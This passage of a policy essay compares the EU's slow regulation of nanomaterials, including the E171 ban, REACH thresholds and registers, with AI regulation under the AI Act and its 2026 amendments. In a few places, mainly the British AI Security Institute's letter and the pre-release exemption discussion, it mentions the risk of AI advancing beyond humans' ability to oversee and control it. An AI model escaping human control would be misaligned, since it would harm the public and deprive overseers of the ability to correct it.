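Titanium dioxide shows how approval under food law deals with small particles. Manufacturers had used it for decades as a white food colouring, under the code E171. France suspended its use in food from January 2020. In May 2021 EFSA concluded that it could no longer consider E171 safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA. The Commission banned the additive in January 2022 without needing proof that it had harmed anyone, and gave companies six months to adapt.

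The legal definition of a nanomaterial contributed little to the ban on E171. According to EFSA, at most half of the particles in E171 are smaller than 100 nanometres, so the additive generally falls outside the 50% rule. The ban covers it in every form. Nano-specific science mattered more, because EFSA had written guidance for assessing the small-particle fraction of materials that are not legally nanomaterials, and it took that fraction into account in its 2021 opinion. The European Commission cites such guidance as evidence that authorities can act on materials outside the definition.

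Approval law did lead to action, but slowly. As late as October 2020, Parliament was objecting to a draft Commission regulation that would have authorised E171 with fewer than 50% of its particles in the nano range. But the food authorities reached a decision on titanium dioxide when ECHA's checks on it under REACH had barely begun.

Parliament and the Commission clashed over the 50% threshold again in 2024, when the Commission adopted a new definition of engineered nanomaterials for food. The European Parliament's *Motion for a resolution on the Commission delegated regulation* (2024) called the threshold arbitrary. It noted that EFSA had suggested considering a lower one for food, such as 10%, and that French inspectors already used 10%. Iron oxide, a colouring found in some dairy products and breakfast cereals, may contain nanoparticles but fall below 50%, and would then need no "nano"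 label. The Commission expected the change to affect very few materials. Parliament adopted the objection on 24 April 2024, which stopped the new definition from taking effect. It had objected to a very similar one in March 2014.

The veto kept a stricter reading of the law possible, but it also left food law without an agreed threshold fifteen years after Parliament had asked for a clear definition. The motion attributed missing labels mainly to weak enforcement and much less to unclear wording. Consumer and environmental groups in several countries had repeatedly found food additives with a significant share of nanoparticles. The Commission's old argument that implementation was the real weakness is fairly convincing, at least for food labels.

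### The inventory that became a website

The public inventory was due by June 2011. In October 2012 the Commission published a staff paper instead, explaining that in 2009 it had been unclear what an "inventory" would involve. The Commission estimated worldwide sales of nanomaterials at about 11.5 million tonnes a year, worth roughly €20 billion. Carbon black accounted for 9.6 million tonnes, amorphous silica for 1.5 million and nanosilver for about 20 tonnes. The paper described uses substance by substance but did not include a list of individual products.

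Lists made by others could not fill that gap. One of the best known, compiled at the Woodrow Wilson Center in Washington, listed around 1,300 products worldwide. The European Commission thought such databases covered only a tiny part of the market and noted that they relied partly on manufacturers' claims. Voluntary reporting schemes in the United Kingdom, France, Denmark, Germany and Ireland had drawn very little response.

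According to the European Commission's memo, more than 99.9% of nanomaterials by volume and sales came from production above one tonne a year, the lowest REACH threshold. The Commission also estimated that 20 to 30 nanomaterial substances were on the European market in significant quantities, while companies and laboratories made several hundred to a few thousand others in small amounts. REACH therefore covered nearly all nanomaterials by weight but may have missed most of the individual substances. The Commission often could not tell whether the low-volume substances were in products or still in research, which an inventory could have shown.

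Since 2013, France has required companies to declare every year any nanomaterial that they make, import or distribute in quantities of at least 100 grams, whereas REACH requires registration only from one tonne. In the first round, companies filed more than 3,000 declarations covering about 500,000 tonnes. Belgium opened a similar register in 2016, and Denmark, Sweden and Norway also introduced reporting duties. The French register tracks materials between businesses but not into shops, so consumers cannot use it to find out which products contain nanomaterials. Regulators have found it useful, however, and ECHA used it to estimate how many REACH registrations were missing.

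The Commission decided not to copy France. It argued in 2012 that the known risks did not justify collecting information on every product, and that existing tools, such as the EU's alert system for dangerous products, could handle any problems. It also pointed out that no nanomaterial had yet been recalled through the EU's rapid alert systems. The lack of recalls is weak evidence of safety, since authorities often do not know which products contain nanomaterials.

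After studying the options, the Commission asked ECHA to run a website, the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials, which opened in 2017. The site combines data from REACH, cosmetics notifications and the national registers, and ECHA commissions studies for it. Companies have no duty to report to it, which spares them another set of forms, but the site has the same gaps as its sources. A material made in small quantities in a country without a register can easily be missing from all of those sources.

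### The case for a separate law

Some researchers wanted to stop amending existing laws one by one. Steffen Foss Hansen, an environmental scientist at the Technical University of Denmark, argued in *Nature Nanotechnology* in 2017 for a separate EU law on nanomaterials, with its own system for registering, evaluating, authorising and categorising them. Such a law could set its own thresholds and so cover materials that REACH does not. It could also require authorisation before sale in sectors that have never had that requirement.

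There are good reasons to doubt that a separate law on nanomaterials would work better overall. More duties would depend on the definition, and the EU institutions have not agreed on one even for food labels. Medicines, novel foods and biocides already go through approval, so a separate law would either duplicate those systems or need exemptions for them. Authorities would also have to assess a wide variety of materials, many of them probably no more hazardous than ordinary chemicals. ECHA has so far examined only a few of the nanoform dossiers it already holds.

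The low-volume gap is the best argument for Hansen's proposal, but lawmakers could close it by setting a lower registration threshold for nanoforms within REACH. That would still need a vote by Parliament and the Council, and since 2025 the Commission has been trying to reduce reporting duties.

The table sets the main demands of 2009 against what followed.

| Parliament's demand | Response | Year | Left undone |
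|---|---|---|---|
| Review of all relevant law within two years | Second regulatory review | 2012 | Nothing, but about a year and a half late |
| Definition in EU law | Recommendation, later revised; adopted for biocides, medical devices and REACH | 2011, 2022 | A common definition that includes food |
| Specific provisions in chemicals law | New REACH annexes, in force from 2020 | 2018 | Registration below one tonne a year |
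| Specific provisions in food law | "Nano" labels; authorisation of engineered nanomaterials as novel foods | 2011, 2015 | An agreed threshold |
| Specific provisions in worker protection law | A study, followed by guidance | 2012–2014 | Binding nano-specific duties |
| Specific provisions in air, water and waste law | Preference for controls at source, such as those under REACH | 2012 | Nano-specific limits, partly for lack of measurement methods |
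| "Nano" on ingredient labels | Rules for cosmetics, food and biocides | 2009–2012 | Products without ingredients lists; consistent enforcement for food |
| Public inventory by June 2011 | Staff paper, then the EU observatory website | 2012, 2017 | A list of products; an EU-wide duty to report |

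## What the episode can and cannot show about laws for AI

The EU adopted a separate law for AI, an option Parliament had decided against for nanomaterials. The AI Act of 2024 classifies AI systems by the risks of their use, and general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, by their capabilities. The United Kingdom, the United States and Australia have relied mainly on existing laws. The arguments about AI closely resemble those made about nanomaterials in 2008 and 2009, although differences between the two technologies limit the comparison.

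### The two arguments applied to AI

Four US federal agencies, including the Federal Trade Commission, said in a joint statement in April 2023 that their existing powers covered automated systems just as they covered other practices. A lender that turns people down because of their race breaks the law whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. General rules like this apply from the first day, and nobody has to settle first whether a product counts as AI. *Learning From Emerging Technology Governance for Guiding Quantum Technology* (Marchant, Bazzi and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the usual American approach to new technologies, in which officials adapt existing statutes and add guidance and voluntary programmes.

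A second argument is that a technology may be the wrong thing to regulate. Bosso (2016), in *Settling into the midstream?*, reviewed nearly 90 papers on governing nanotechnology and asked whether regulators should look at what a material is made of, how it behaves or what it is for. Bosso suspected they should look at what it is for, in which case "nano" might not be a useful category. "AI" could be too broad a category for the same reason, since software that ranks job applicants and software that steers a crane pose very different risks.

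Rules for a technology can also go out of date quickly, as the AI Act already has. The Commission's 2021 proposal classified systems by use, and Parliament and the Council had to add a chapter on general-purpose models during the negotiations. In July 2026, before the main duties on high-risk systems applied, they amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which officials call the Digital Omnibus on AI. Its changes included a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

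But the ban also shows what specific rules can add. Making such images may already be a crime, as the preamble acknowledges, but criminal law mostly deals with the person who made the image, after it has been made. Since 2 December 2026 the AI Act has prohibited companies from selling a system that foreseeably produces such images unless it has reasonable safeguards, so authorities can act before there is a victim.

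The same gap exists in the case of the lender. A rejected applicant sees only the refusal, and a regulator needs some reason to investigate. If nobody compared the system's decisions across racial groups, there may be no evidence of discrimination. The AI Act lists credit scoring as a high-risk use and will require the provider to check the system's data for bias and keep records. General law can make testing for bias harder, because data protection rules restrict the use of information on race or health that a test may need. The AI Act gives providers of high-risk systems limited permission to use this information, and the 2026 law extended the permission to other providers and to organisations that use AI systems. MEPs had a similar complaint in 2009, when companies could comply with the law without anyone finding out whether a material was dangerous.

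### What governments had done by late 2026

The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, as *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (EUbusiness, 2026) reported. The rules on general-purpose models are now enforceable, but those on high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

British ministers accept that AI needs specific safeguards but have not yet proposed making them law. In his statement of 30 November, *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), Prime Minister Andy Burnham called for an international agreement on human control of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and uses that benefit the public. The statement proposes no AI bill, but it promises a cybersecurity bill that would require essential services and data centres to report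 serious attacks within 24 hours. These plans would give the likely targets of AI-assisted attacks a legal duty to report, but the government is only asking AI developers to be open.

In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), Burnham quotes a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The institute said that AI "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control" it, but called this view highly uncertain. Liam Byrne, one of the MPs questioning Burnham, said that Anthropic, a leading AI developer, had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. If so, this is a weakness of voluntary disclosure, because the company decides what the public can see.

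The US Congress has passed no comprehensive AI law, but some states have passed AI laws. A 2025 California law, for example, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. In December 2025, Australia published a National AI Plan that builds on existing law, and dropped an earlier proposal for mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI.

### Comparing the rules part by part

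The European Parliament passed the 2026 law by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026). The table compares the rules for nanomaterials with those of the AI Act and shows what the new law changed.

| Part of the law | Nanomaterials | AI Act | Change in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definition | At least half the particles between 1 and 100 nanometres | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs | A clearer, narrower test for when AI is a "safety component" |
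| Quantity that triggers duties | One tonne per company per year under REACH | 10²⁵ training operations for the strictest duties on general-purpose models | None |
| Test methods | Some missing or unsuitable | Technical standards, most of them unfinished | High-risk duties postponed |
| Evidence before sale | REACH dossier; approval in some sectors | Proof that a high-risk system meets the requirements, often from the provider itself | Sectoral rules can replace some duties |
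| Public register | National registers and an EU website | EU database of high-risk systems | Shorter entries for systems that claim an exemption |

A material that meets the 50% rule may be subject to nano-specific duties, but few duties apply to software just because it is an AI system. Most depend on whether its use is high-risk, which companies and regulators are likely to dispute. One test is whether the AI is a safety component of a product. Under the 2026 law, software that serves only convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. For example, software that shortens the wait for a lift would not normally qualify, but software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger would. The provider states the system's intended purpose, and that description helps determine which rules apply. Officials had a related problem under REACH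 when they relied on companies to label their substances as nanomaterials.

The figure of 10²⁵, a one followed by 25 zeros, is the number of calculations a computer performs while training a model. A model above this threshold is presumed to pose "systemic risk", and its provider must test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. Like tonnage, training computation is fairly easy to measure but only loosely related to danger. It does not account for improvements in training methods, just as mass does not account for surface area. If developers halved the computation needed for a given ability every year, a model that needs 8 × 10²⁵ calculations today would need only 10²⁵ in three years, and after that an equally capable model could fall below the threshold.

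The AI Act deals with this better than REACH does, because the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include its capabilities and its number of users. The Commission can also change the threshold itself unless Parliament or the Council objects within three months, which is much easier than changing the one-tonne limit in REACH. But the Commission has to know enough about a smaller model to suspect that it is dangerous, and the model's provider has fewer duties to supply that information.

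The lack of test methods has caused as much trouble for the AI Act as it did for REACH. A company that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard with official EU recognition, is presumed to comply with the corresponding legal requirement. According to *AI Act*, a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, the Commission requested standards for high-risk systems in 2023. The standards bodies missed the first deadline in April 2025 and an extended one that August. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It pointed companies to a code of practice, but following the code does not give them the same presumption of compliance.

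Lawmakers responded by postponing the duties. The rules for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products moved to August 2028. In 2020, by contrast, the EU applied its new requirements for nanoforms before every test was ready. Although AI has a separate law, its high-risk rules now follow the order the Commission preferred in 2008, with methods first and binding duties later.

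Raposo (2026) considers the demands on high-risk systems excessive and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they delay those demands without fixing them. A delay does not improve a badly designed requirement, but it does give companies more time to sell systems without meeting the well-designed ones.

The AI Act's high-risk rules are also milder than they might sound. Among the listed uses, only biometric systems, such as facial recognition, currently involve an outside assessor, and other providers check their own systems. For AI in regulated products, the product law may require an independent assessment, although some manufacturers can avoid one by following harmonised standards. This makes the Act closer to REACH than to the approval systems for medicines and novel foods.

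Products already on sale also get generous treatment, well short of "no data, no market". A high-risk system that enters the market before the rules apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. The 2026 preamble extends this exemption to later copies, so a company that sells one unit in time can keep selling the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

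General-purpose models do not need approval either. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, which can be before training ends. But the text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market, apart from tests in real-world conditions. This stage mattered less for REACH, because few people come into contact with a chemical in a laboratory. AI companies now use their models to build new ones, and the British institute's concern about losing control is partly about what happens before release. The exemption may not cover a company's own use of an AI system, which can count as putting it into service.

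The AI Act's database comes closer to the inventory that MEPs wanted in 2009 than anything the EU has built for nanomaterials. Providers must register most systems with a listed high-risk use before selling them. They must also register a system with such a use if they consider it harmless enough to be exempt. The Commission had proposed dropping this second duty. Parliament and the Council kept it but shortened the entries, which no longer include a summary of the provider's reasons for claiming the exemption or the countries where the system is on sale. The provider must still document its reasons, and national authorities can ask for them, but outside researchers cannot look them up. The database will probably remain fairly empty until the high-risk rules apply.

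### Moving AI products back to sectoral law

The 2026 law also moved part of the AI Act towards the approach Parliament had wanted for nanomaterials. The Act has two lists of product laws. It applies alongside the sectoral law for products covered by the first list, while for those covered by the second, such as aircraft, its requirements take effect only through the sector's own rules. Disagreement over these lists held up a deal in April 2026, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

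The compromise moved machinery from the first list to the second. The Commission must now add requirements for high-risk AI to the EU's machinery regulation. These requirements must provide a level of protection consistent with the AI Act and apply by 2 August 2028. For products still on the first list, such as medical devices, the Commission has until August 2027 to specify where sectoral rules protect people equally well and can replace duties under the Act.

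The AI Act will also rely in part on other existing laws. A high-risk system that meets the EU's cybersecurity law for digital products can count as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. For AI in very large online platforms, officials will start with the risk assessments that the Digital Services Act already requires.

This seems a sensible way to avoid testing the same crane twice, provided the new machinery rules arrive on time. The Commission now has a legal deadline, which it lacked for the REACH annexes. That helps, but the EU has already missed several deadlines in carrying out the AI Act.

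### How far the comparison goes

The researchers Andrew Maynard and Sean Dudley compare nanotechnology with AI in an article for The Conversation. They argue that nanotechnology succeeded because the field consulted a wide range of people, including many who were not experts in it, and they think AI policy relies too heavily on company executives and technical specialists. Maynard helped to lead the American work on nanotechnology risks, so this is partly an insider's assessment. Their main evidence is that many of today's products depend on nanotechnology. This shows that the industry did well, but it is weak evidence of how much regulators learned. They do not discuss the 2009 resolution or the choice between general and specific law.

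Bosso is less optimistic. American regulators were still applying statutes from the 1970s to nanomaterials because organised interests could not agree on changes, and Bosso expected no fundamental reform without a perceived crisis. The EU amended REACH without such a crisis, but slowly. Bosso also recalls that early writers on nanotechnology often compared it with genetically modified crops, which some scholars thought overdone. The same caution applies to using nanomaterials as a guide to AI.

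Marchant and colleagues draw 15 lessons from biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI for the governance of quantum technology. One theme is the balance between binding law and soft law, meaning expectations that governments cannot directly enforce. Europe's experience with nanomaterials is a warning against relying on soft law for information, since companies reported little until reporting became mandatory.

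The biggest difference is the law that each technology started with. MEPs could ask for amendments because chemicals already had a registration system and an agency to run it. Machinery and medical devices have comparable systems, so lawmakers can add AI rules to them. Data protection, consumer and product safety laws covered some uses of general-purpose models, but no EU law required developers to register a model or report its capabilities, and the Commission set up its AI Office only in January 2024. Parliament's preference for amendments in 2009 is therefore a poor argument against a separate law for these models, although it supports the recent change for machinery.

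AI also changes much faster than nanomaterials. Nearly eleven years passed between Parliament's resolution and the new REACH duties, but many of the pigments on sale in 2009 had changed little by 2020. The AI Act will take seven years from proposal to full effect, and the models of 2021 are already obsolete. Burnham told MPs that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November 2026 than in the previous six months combined. Such rapid change makes delays in regulation more harmful, but it also makes detailed technical rules go out of date sooner. Duties to test a model and report the results should last longer than rules about how to build it.

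It is hard to say how much harm the slow rules on nanomaterials caused. People may have been exposed to titanium dioxide in food and to hazardous carbon tubes for years before regulators acted, but we cannot tell from the food ban or the carcinogen classification how many became ill. A lack of known victims does not prove that the delay was harmless either. Bosso points out that the damage from synthetic pesticides took decades to detect, and researchers will struggle to trace the effects of nanomaterials if nobody recorded who was exposed.

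Some AI harms come to light much sooner. Britain's government suspected within days that AI tools had enabled an attack on its work and pensions ministry in November 2026. Under general law, the authorities can deal with many such cases by investigating and punishing those responsible. General law offers much less protection against the loss of control that the AI Security Institute fears, because the damage might be impossible to undo by the time a court or regulator could act.
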